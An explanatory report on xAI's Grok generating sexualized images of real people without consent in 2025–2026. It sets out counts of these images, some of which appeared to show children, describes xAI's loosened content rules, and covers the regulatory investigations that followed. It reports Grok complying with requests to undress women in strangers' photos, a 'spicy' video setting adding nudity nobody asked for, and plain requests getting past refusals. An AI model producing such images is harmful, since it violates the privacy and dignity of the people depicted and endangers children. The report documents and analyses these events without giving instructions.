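# The launch of Grok Imagine 1.0 during the investigations into Grok's sexualized images

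## Grok Imagine before December 2025

On 2 February 2026 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, released Grok Imagine 1.0. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, it turns text, alone or combined with images or video, into clips of up to ten seconds with dialogue, sound effects and music. At the time, the European Commission, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and Canada's privacy commissioner were investigating xAI, the social network X, or both, over sexualized images of real people that Grok had made without their consent. By one estimate, Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days that winter.

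By December 2025, X users had been getting Grok to edit photos of women to show them in their underwear since at least that spring.

### Grok, xAI and X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded xAI in 2023. Grok came out that November. The corporate links between the two companies appear in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a finding under Canada's privacy law for businesses. X Corp. runs the social network and xAI develops Grok. Since 28 March 2025 both have belonged to the same holding company, and on 2 February 2026, the day of the 1.0 release, Musk's rocket company SpaceX became that holding company's parent. (xAI later took the name SpaceXAI.)

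People can get images from Grok in four places. The most public is the @Grok account, which xAI runs on X. When a user tags it under a post, it replies in the thread, and everyone who can read the thread can see the image. Grok in X, which X Corp. provides, is a chatbot tab in the X app and website. Standalone Grok is xAI's own app and the website grok.com, and it has some settings that the versions on X lack. Images made in the tab or in standalone Grok stay private unless the user shares them. The fourth is the API, which lets other companies' software use xAI's models for a fee.

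A restriction in one of these places does not necessarily apply in the others. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that in January 2026 xAI blocked sexualized images of identifiable people on the @Grok account six days before it did so in Grok in X and standalone Grok. xAI had never assessed the @Grok account's privacy risks separately. It told the commissioner that the account was only another way to reach existing functions. The commissioner disagreed, and xAI's view seems hard to defend, because an image posted directly to a public thread does a kind of harm that the same image in a private chat does not do unless someone shares it.

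The complaints repeatedly use two terms from law and policy. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or an image generator. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes generated images in many legal systems. "Sexualized image" is broader than either term and covers any picture of a real or invented person who is nude, in a sexual pose, or wearing underwear, swimwear or transparent clothing. Laws differ on which images count as "intimate", which matters for Grok because so many of its pictures showed people in bikinis rather than nude.

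### From a borrowed model to Grok Imagine

Grok could not generate images until August 2024. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) offered the feature to paying X subscribers as an experiment with FLUX.1, a model from the German startup Black Forest Labs. There were few rules about what users could request, which Fortune (2024) took to be deliberate. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* mentioned a reported ban on nudity but noted that xAI had not published its exact policies.

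In December 2024 xAI introduced its own image model, code-named Aurora. *Grok Image Generation Release* (xAI, 2024) advertised photorealistic rendering and realistic portraits of people, and promised that X users would soon be able to upload a picture and have Grok edit it.

Image editing caused most of the later trouble because it starts from a photograph of a particular person. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI enabled the @Grok account to generate images from text in March 2025 and to edit images about a month later. Users could then tag the account beneath a stranger's photo and have it post an altered version in the replies.

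Within weeks, users were asking Grok to undress women in photos the women had posted, as Maiberg (2025) reported on 6 May in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, for the news site 404 Media. Grok replied in the thread with a picture of the same woman in lingerie or a bikini, or sometimes with a link to a chat that would produce one. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had alerted 404 Media to the practice. Requests for full nudity failed, as Newcombe noted in Gizmodo, and the number of users making such requests appeared to be in the dozens. Grok began refusing the requests after the 404 Media report, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

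xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine in July 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who says the new model was better at preserving a person's face when it edited a photo. xAI made it available in standalone Grok, in Grok in X and on the @Grok account. Most other accounts date Grok Imagine to 4 August, when xAI launched it as a tool for making images and videos.

### Spicy mode

To make a video, users had Grok draw a still picture, then chose one of four presets to animate it: custom, normal, fun or spicy. Mati Roy, an xAI employee, wrote on X that the videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity". PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* quoted the post after it was deleted.

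Grok Imagine at first required an iPhone and a $30 subscription. Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, cited Musk's figure of more than 34 million images within two days and his description of the release as an early beta "optimized for maximum fun". By 7 August xAI had made the tool free for everyone.

Reporters started testing Grok Imagine on celebrities almost immediately. For The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), Jess Weatherbed made one nonsexual request for pictures of the singer. Grok returned more than 30 images, several of which showed Swift in revealing clothes. Weatherbed opened one, selected the "spicy" setting, confirmed a birth year, and got a topless video on the first attempt. Some of the other images produced videos with suggestive movement but no nudity, while several others produced videos that removed most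 of her clothing.

The still-image generator was stricter than the video tool. It returned blank squares when Weatherbed asked outright for nude pictures, whether of Swift or of people in general. The video tool produced nothing sexual in any of her tests with pictures of children. So xAI had working filters against nudity in the image generator, but a setting in the video tool added nudity that the user had not requested to a picture of a named woman. The Verge did not report how many of Weatherbed's attempts produced nudity, so it is unclear how often this happened.

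Other outlets got similar but less consistent results. Ticong describes a Deadline test in which a harmless request about the actress Scarlett Johansson produced a clip exposing her underwear, though the tool blocked some attempts. Gizmodo found that requests about women often produced topless or nude footage, while requests about men such as Musk, Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama showed them shirtless at most. The BBC's *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* reports that some of Gizmodo's videos came back blurred, with a notice that they had been moderated. The BBC could not independently verify the clips.

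xAI's own acceptable use policy banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft a British ban on pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that platforms like X could have prevented the clips and had made "a deliberate choice not to". A test of outputs can't prove intent. But Roy's post does show that people at xAI knew the setting could produce nudity, and Swift was about the most predictable target available. The Verge had picked her because sexual deepfakes of her had spread on X in January 2024, and the team assumed that any protection for celebrities would start with her.

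In August 2025, British law banned generating pornographic deepfakes only if they depicted a child or served as revenge porn. Parliament had passed a wider ban that was not yet in force. Ofcom told the BBC that services with AI tools capable of generating pornography already fell under the Online Safety Act, the 2023 UK law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Since the end of July, the rules had required robust age checks on explicit material, but Grok had asked Weatherbed only for a date of birth.

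### The consumer groups' complaint

In the United States, fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety organizations asked for an investigation in a letter dated 14 August. The groups announced the letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025), the next day. They sent it to the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, the 93 US Attorneys' offices and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI Tool* (2025).

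The groups argued that xAI was knowingly facilitating nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), and counted 38 states with laws against AI-generated NCII. They also alleged unfair and deceptive trade practices, along with possible violations of children's privacy law and of people's right to control the use of their likeness. Their claim about training data was largely inference, since xAI does not disclose which photographs it trains its models on. Their complaint about the age check was more concrete. On phones, the form came with the birth year 2000 already selected, and on the web, only the button for adults was highlighted.

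The letter reports a test from 11 August, in which the Consumer Federation of America and its co-signatories found that xAI offered the spicy option only for pictures Grok had generated, not for real photos that users uploaded. The generated pictures could still closely resemble real people. The groups wrote that removing the limit would be "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment", and they predicted a torrent of deepfakes if xAI did so.

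They were right about the torrent, but it came from the @Grok account rather than the Grok Imagine tool. The letter dealt with the tool and did not mention the account, which had been editing strangers' photos in public three months earlier. Winters (2026) wrote to the authorities again on 5 January, in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, and made the contrast between the two central to his case. The August product had made it somewhat harder to use real photos, but the @Grok account was now undressing people on command in a public feed.

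### The Washington Post on xAI's decisions in 2025

The most detailed account of why xAI built the product this way is a Washington Post investigation published on 2 February 2026, the same day as the 1.0 release. For *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. They write that some of these people spoke on condition of anonymity, but the article names none of the former employees, and Dodds, in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, describes them all as anonymous. Readers therefore cannot identify the sources for most of what the article reports about decisions inside the companies.

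The Post obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff who helped shape Grok's responses to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content." Two former employees confirmed that they received it in the spring of 2025. The Post also verified instructions from grok.com's source code that told Grok's companion characters to use sexual and emotional appeals to keep users talking.

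The evidence of pressure to raise use is weaker. Two people told the Post that Musk, after leaving government in May 2025, became a constant presence at xAI and promoted a metric called "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Grok then ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings. Over the same months, according to former staff, xAI relaxed its rules on sexual material. It had told several teams to skip such content when reviewing data, so that the model would not learn to make it. By summer that had changed, and one person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nudes.

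That person also said that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. This figure is one worker's recollection rather than a measured rate, but it suggests that the refusals seen in May did little to fix the problem. A June post on X with more than 27 million views also suggests this. In it, a user pointed out that Grok was still altering photos of real women in this way.

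Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X typically caught child sexual abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known images, a method that doesn't catch newly edited pictures. Safety staff at X also struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact.

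Other outlets repeated the figure for the size of xAI's AI safety team. It had two or three people for most of 2025, again according to two sources, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. The count excludes X's own safety staff and a small group of senior leaders responsible for product safety and model behaviour, three of whom announced their departures in early December. The Decoder quotes another unnamed former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", which is too sweeping to be literally true, given the filters that The Verge ran into.

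The companies' own assessments are better evidence. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI's privacy assessment had rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk. X Corp. had assessed Aurora but did not extend that assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026. This evidence is consistent with a company loosening its rules on sexual content without working out what users would do next. It does not show that Musk wanted Grok to undress real people, and no one in the Post's article describes him ordering it.

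Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. X and xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that they had never intended to generate sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people and had safeguards in place before the scandal. In January, Musk had said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes does something unexpected, and that xAI then fixes the bug immediately. But users in May 2025 got their edits by asking for them in plain words, and Weatherbed got a topless video that year by choosing an option from a menu, so Musk's explanation describes 2025 poorly, though it may fit some cases.

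## The sexualized images of December 2025 and January 2026

X users had been requesting sexualized image edits since the spring of 2025. The practice became widespread in the last days of December, about a week after xAI made image editing much easier to find on X.

### The "Edit Image" button

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted, on 23–24 December 2025. The button opened grok.com, where the user typed in a change and then downloaded the result or posted it on X. X did not notify the person whose picture it was, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), and Creative Bloq found no way to opt out.

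Both outlets reproduce complaints about the button that users posted on 24 December, which supports the commissioner's date, and Musk promoted the feature the next day. Some sources date the feature as late as 29 December. That date seems to come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit whose count of Grok's images begins then. In Red Hot Cyber's summary of that count, the launch is eleven days before 9 January, which is 29 December.

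By April 2025, X's mobile app already let users edit images with Grok from a menu that opened when they pressed and held a picture, as Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reports. Results from the button stayed private until a user posted them, while the @Grok account replied publicly, and the commissioner found that the account was the main source of the problem.

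The timing suggests that Musk's posts on 31 December contributed more than the button to the increase in public images, though people may well have learned from the button that Grok could edit any photo they saw. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) compares the account's output before and after that day, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before, which include the button's first week, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose from about 35,000 to about 490,000.

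Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself and her cat on X just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day users asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and nearly naked pictures of her soon circulated on the site. When she protested on X, others asked for more explicit pictures, she told Reuters (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026).

### Five counts

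Reuters also reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers a week of the account's images, collected for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analyzed 24 hours of Grok's output. Bloomberg reported her results in an article that also ran in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The Times and the CCDH published the two largest estimates on 22 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's exact figures.

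| Count | Period | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images from the @Grok account | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| CCDH (The Decoder) | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images from the account | A photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; sexual fluids | 12,995 images (65%), or about 3 million in total; 101 appeared to show children, or about 23,000 in total |
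| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December–8 January | 4.4 million images from the account, of which AI models checked 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Public requests to Grok | Requests to edit a photo so that its subject appeared in a bikini | 102 requests; Grok met at least 21 fully and 7 partly |
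| Genevieve Oh (The Star) | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Images from the account | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

Reuters' figures are better evidence of how easily people got such edits than of how many there were. Grok fully or partly met at least 28 of the 102 requests, or 27 percent. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, and Reuters could not always establish whether Grok had complied. The real rate could therefore have been much higher, perhaps near the 90 percent one former xAI worker estimated.

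Oh's count of 6,700 sexualized images an hour comes to about 160,000 a day, less than the Times's average of 200,000, which covers only women, and far below the CCDH's 273,000. Oh also calculated that 85 percent of all Grok's images were sexualized, the highest share in any of the counts. If that share held on 5–6 January, the account posted about 190,000 images in those 24 hours, less than half the daily average in the Times's data. Either Grok posted unusually few images that day or Oh's collection missed many of them. The article doesn't include Oh's method for collecting or classifying the images.

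The same article compares Grok with the top five other sites that publish undressing images, which "averaged 79" new images an hour. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* takes 79 as the total for all five, which would put Grok's output at about 85 times theirs. If 79 is the average for each site, the five together published about 395 an hour, and Grok's output was about 17 times theirs. X was the biggest source by a wide margin on either reading.

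Bouchaud's data also give some indication of whose pictures people were editing. Of the replies that mentioned the @Grok account, 97.5 percent appeared under somebody else's post, although only about a quarter of all mentions were requests for images. Public figures appeared in 6 percent of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later brief from AI Forensics, found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent by 13–14 January, after xAI began restricting the account.

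### How the CCDH reached 3 million and 23,000

The CCDH estimated its totals by scaling up from a sample of 20,000 images. The account posted about 4.62 million images on X in the period, so each image in the sample represents about 231. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images and 101 images of apparent children, which gives estimated totals of 3,002,712 and 23,338.

Sampling error has little effect on the larger total. With a random sample this size, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2.97 to 3.03 million. Mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the AI model that labelled the images, could matter more. Red Hot Cyber gives the model's F1 score as 95 percent, a measure that combines precision (how many of the flagged images really were sexualized) with recall (how many of the sexualized images the model flagged). If that score applies to the "sexualized" label, the model could have overcounted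 by up to about a tenth if most of its errors were false alarms, or undercounted by up to about a tenth if most were missed images. The total would then lie between 2.7 and 3.3 million.

The figure for children is based on far fewer images, so chance affects it much more. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly its square root, which is about 10 for the 101 images in the sample. The 95 percent interval is therefore about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. This interval does not account for classifier errors. The CCDH checked all 101 images by hand, which should remove most false positives but cannot recover images that the classifier missed. The figure also excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which the CCDH estimated separately.

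Bouchaud's figures suggest a lower rate. A manual check of that sample found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent, compared with the CCDH's 0.5 percent. Chance alone can't explain the gap, but the two studies covered different dates, and the CCDH's definition also includes sexual poses. (Bouchaud's more prominent figure of 2 percent covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.) At 0.15 percent, 4.62 million images would include about 7,000 such images. So the account probably posted thousands of sexualized images of apparent children in those eleven days, but the figure of 23,000 is less certain than the interval suggests.

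According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 percent of the images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

### Why the Times's estimate is lower

The Times's and the CCDH's estimates differ by about 1.2 million images. The CCDH's longer study period explains little of the difference, because the account posted far less before 31 December. Applying the CCDH's 65 percent to the Times's 4.4 million images still gives almost 2.9 million.

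Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. The Times counted only women, while the CCDH included men and children. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81 percent of the people in minimal attire. If the same was true of the CCDH's images, counting only women would lower its share from 65 to about 53 percent, roughly halfway to the Times's 41.

The rest of the difference probably reflects the Times's stricter test. Conger and colleagues call their estimate conservative. They used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, which would include ordinary beach pictures that a model looking for sexual content might well exclude. Both estimates can therefore be right, but the Times's is safer to quote for sexualized images of women.

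Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times reached a figure in the millions with its own method, so the evidence for the scale of the problem does not depend on the CCDH alone.

### Consent and private images

Neither estimate measured whether the people shown had consented. The CCDH did not look at the requests behind the images, as Engadget notes, so its count of 3 million includes images of invented people and could include users' edited photos of themselves. The Times also judged the images by what they showed.

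In a smaller study, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin analyzed about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters requested nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. This supports the view that most of the activity was abusive. Multiplying that share by 3 million would not give a reliable count of nonconsensual images, however, because the sample was small and the researcher counted requests rather than the resulting images.

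The CCDH sampled only images that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), and the Times counted posts by Grok's account. Both estimates therefore also omit images made in private chats with Grok in X or in standalone Grok, as well as edits that people made with the new button and then downloaded or posted themselves.

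The limited evidence about standalone Grok suggests more explicit material. Google had indexed some content that users shared by link, and Wired reported in early January that this content included photorealistic sexual videos. AI Forensics analyzed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it showed people who the group suspected were minors, and it reported those cases to the French authorities. Nobody can estimate a total from these findings, because the content users chose to share is not a random sample of what they made.

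### Responses from Musk, X and xAI

X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they became aware of the problem on 28 December and began searching for violating images that day. xAI said almost nothing publicly. The @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized image of minors that called the incident "a failure in safeguards", but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it and that xAI had not issued it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted another Grok post, which promised urgent fixes to "lapses in safeguards". Chatbots readily produce apologies and promises on request, so such posts are poor evidence of what the company knew or planned.

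Reuters and Fortune (2026) reported that xAI answered journalists' questions with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". On 2 January, Musk posted laughing emojis in response to AI edits that showed famous people, including himself, in bikinis. The next day he warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

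Musk's warning did not address Grok's own role. Punishing users does little for someone whose picture is already public, and bikini edits may not be illegal in some places. X's enforcement was also unreliable. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her and that X never answered her reports. She also reported a different post by one of the two users, and X found no violation. The Star notes that the altered images were still up at publication. X and xAI did not limit the Grok account's image tools to paying users until 8 January, eleven days after they say they started work on the problem.

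The companies later blamed "adversarial users" who disguised their requests in innocuous language. But AI Forensics found that simple requests still worked, as they had in the spring. The requests that Reuters saw Grok fulfil were just as direct.

On 14 January, hours before X announced wider restrictions, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." TechRadar's *‘It will refuse to produce anything illegal’* observed that Musk was denying something nobody had alleged, since the reports were about sexualized images of minors, not specifically nude ones. The public counts do not contradict his literal words, because the CCDH's 101 images and Bouchaud's 30 met definitions that include swimwear and underwear, and neither study published a separate number for nudity. But the counts contradict the impression his statement gives, that Grok had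 no problem with images of children.

Musk's "literally zero" is harder to reconcile with the output of standalone Grok. A week before his post, Wired and AI Forensics had reported sexually explicit material from grok.com that appeared to include minors. Musk may not have read the report, or may have doubted that the material showed minors, and a statement about what he was aware of is almost impossible to disprove. But xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to work out how many harmful or nonconsensual deepfakes of adults or minors standalone Grok had made.

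## Investigations open when Grok Imagine 1.0 was released

When xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0 on 2 February 2026, at least five authorities had open investigations that covered Grok's sexualized images: the Paris prosecutor, Ofcom, California's attorney general, Canada's privacy commissioner and the European Commission. All five had begun investigating the images in January. Three of them (Paris, Ofcom and the Commission) were investigating X rather than xAI, which limited what they could do about the release, especially in standalone Grok.

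### The French criminal case

France could act within a day or two because a criminal case against X already existed. In January 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official, about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference. That July the office asked the gendarmerie to investigate the company and individuals (Parquet de Paris, 2025). It named two offences unrelated to sexual images: tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as part of an organized group.

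Prosecutors widened the case in November 2025 to cover Holocaust denial by Grok, according to a timeline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. They also added complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk's X Offices in France* attributes this addition to a drop in X's reports about France to the US clearing house for CSAM. The reports fell by 81.4 percent between June and October, after X changed its detection tool. So the CSAM part of the French case began with concerns about how X detected illegal uploads, before the wave of Grok images in December.

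French ministers brought the images into the case on 2 January 2026, when they reported Grok's "sexual and sexist" output to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal" (Rose, 2026, *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors*). The ministers only made referrals, although Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content* (2026) calls this a government investigation. They notified the prosecutor under Article 40 of the code of criminal procedure, which requires officials to report offences they learn of, and alerted Pharos, the state's reporting platform for illegal online content, to get the images removed. They also asked the media regulator Arcom to look at X's compliance with the Digital Services Act.

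Two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, contacted the prosecutor the same day. The prosecutor's office told Politico that it had added the facts to its existing case and that the deepfake offence carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison and a €60,000 fine (Durand, Herrero and Marzolf, 2026, *France to investigate deepfakes of women stripped naked by Grok*).

That fine is trivial for a company of X's size. The case mattered more because it was criminal, so prosecutors could search offices, summon executives and seek charges against individuals. Some of the other offences also carry heavier sentences. Arcom had a milder response: on 15 January it warned X that it would be liable if it ignored reports of nonconsensual sexual images or CSAM from Grok, and told victims to complain to the regulator if X did nothing, according to MLex's *X warned by French media regulator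 on Grok's sexualized images* (2026).

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom judges whether a platform took appropriate steps to protect people in the UK, and doesn't rule on individual posts.

Ofcom was investigating whether X had assessed the risk that people in Britain would see illegal content, and the separate risks to children. It was also examining whether X had taken appropriate steps to keep non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material away from users, and whether it had removed illegal content quickly once it knew about it. The investigation also covered X's age checks for pornography and its regard for privacy law.

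One of the duties requires a platform to update its risk assessments before it makes any significant change to its service. Ofcom opened the case three weeks before Grok Imagine 1.0 was released, so it was looking at earlier changes, but adding a more capable video generator to X would again raise the question of whether X had updated its assessments first.

Ofcom can order a company to fix a breach and fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. The court can make such an order on an interim basis, but Ofcom called this a significant intervention. Ofcom's ordinary procedure is slow because it gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision and hears the company's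 response before making a final decision.

Ofcom had opened its investigation only against X, because of reports about the @Grok account. It had received a separate response from xAI on 9 January and was still assessing whether to investigate xAI's provision of Grok. The Act protects people in the UK, and Ofcom said platforms could protect them without changing what users elsewhere see. X could therefore satisfy Ofcom with a geoblock and leave the same function running in other countries.

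X announced new limits on the @Grok account in mid-January. Ofcom welcomed them on 15 January and kept the investigation open.

### California's case against xAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported. It was the case most closely related to Grok Imagine, since CyberScoop's *California AG launches investigation into X's sexualized deepfakes* describes spicy mode as the investigation's focus.

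Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. He demanded that the company stop creating or publishing sexually explicit deepfakes of minors or people who had not consented, helping others to do so, and creating or helping to distribute any image of an apparent minor in real or simulated sexual conduct (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

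The announcement attributes the spread of nonconsensual images to spicy mode. This explanation is doubtful for images that the @Grok account posted, because users did not choose a preset there, but it is more plausible for standalone Grok. According to CalMatters (2026), Bonta acknowledged that xAI had made changes that week but said their effect was unclear.

Bonta relied partly on a state law on pornographic deepfakes that had taken effect about two weeks earlier. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), anyone who creates and intentionally discloses such material without consent is liable, and so is anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" that conduct. The penalty in a case brought by a public prosecutor is $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the person depicted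 suffered harm. A thousand violations would cost at least $25 million. (CalMatters links the $25,000 penalty to websites that fail to comply within 30 days. In the statute, the 30 days apply only to companies that supply services to a deepfake pornography site.)

Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who used to work on sex crimes for the Los Angeles district attorney, told CalMatters that X and xAI appeared to be violating the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote the law, said it was designed for exactly what was happening on X.

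The California law covers only images of a person who is nude or engaged in sexual conduct, and it defines nudity as visible genitals, pubic area, anus or, for women, nipples. Some pictures of people in transparent clothing would meet that definition, but an ordinary bikini edit would not. The law presumes that a "deepfake pornography service" knew there was no consent, but only if the service's primary purpose is making such material. Grok has many other uses, so California would probably have to prove that xAI knew or should have known there was no consent.

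The deepfake law also exempts conduct that federal law protects, including under Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 is a poor fit here because Grok generates the image itself, but xAI could still raise it. The cease-and-desist letter also cites other laws, including the state's child pornography statutes and its unfair competition law, so the case did not depend on the deepfake law alone.

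### The letter from 35 attorneys general

On 23 January, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) lists the signatories, who represented 31 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. California's attorney general did not sign. Five months before the letter, consumer groups had asked every state's attorney general to investigate Grok Imagine.

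According to the Washington State Attorney General, the letter asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove what it had already made, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. The signatories accepted that xAI's recent limits seemed to have reduced the volume of this material, but wanted assurances that the limits were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced". They also said the ability to make such images appeared to be "a feature, not a bug".

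The joint letter was not an investigation, and the two offices' announcements mention no penalty or deadline. It notified xAI, ten days before the release, that most US states doubted whether the company's safeguards would last. It also pointed to a stronger obligation under the Take It Down Act, a federal law that requires platforms to honour requests to remove NCII and that authorities could enforce from May 2026.

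### The European Commission's investigation

On 26 January, a week before the release, the European Commission opened a new investigation into Grok's functions on X. It also extended its December 2023 investigation into the systems that choose which posts users see (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

In its new investigation, the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, including the spread of illegal content, harm linked to gender-based violence, and serious damage to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised". Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights as "collateral damage of its service",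 according to EU Reporter's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Paypers notes that the Commission stressed that opening proceedings does not predetermine the result. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was assisting because X has its EU base there.

If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover or income for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes investigating, which made it one of the few authorities that could, in principle, have stopped a new function quickly.

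### Whether the EU's duty to assess new functions covered Grok Imagine 1.0

The Commission was also investigating whether X had sent it a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them. This obligation builds on Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before introducing any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include foreseeable harm to human dignity, private life, personal data and the rights of the child.

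Once a platform finishes an assessment, it must send the report to the Commission and the national regulator "without undue delay", according to European Commission guidance. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, writes that the clause turns a product launch into a "regulatory event". This is true in that a launch can create a legal duty, but a platform does not have to wait for the Commission to approve its assessment, and an open investigation did not by itself prohibit X from adding a new function.

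Whether a video generator would trigger the Article 34 duty depends first on where people could use it. The article applies to X as a very large platform, so it would cover Grok Imagine 1.0 in the Grok tab or on the @Grok account, but not obviously in standalone Grok or the API, which xAI provides separately.

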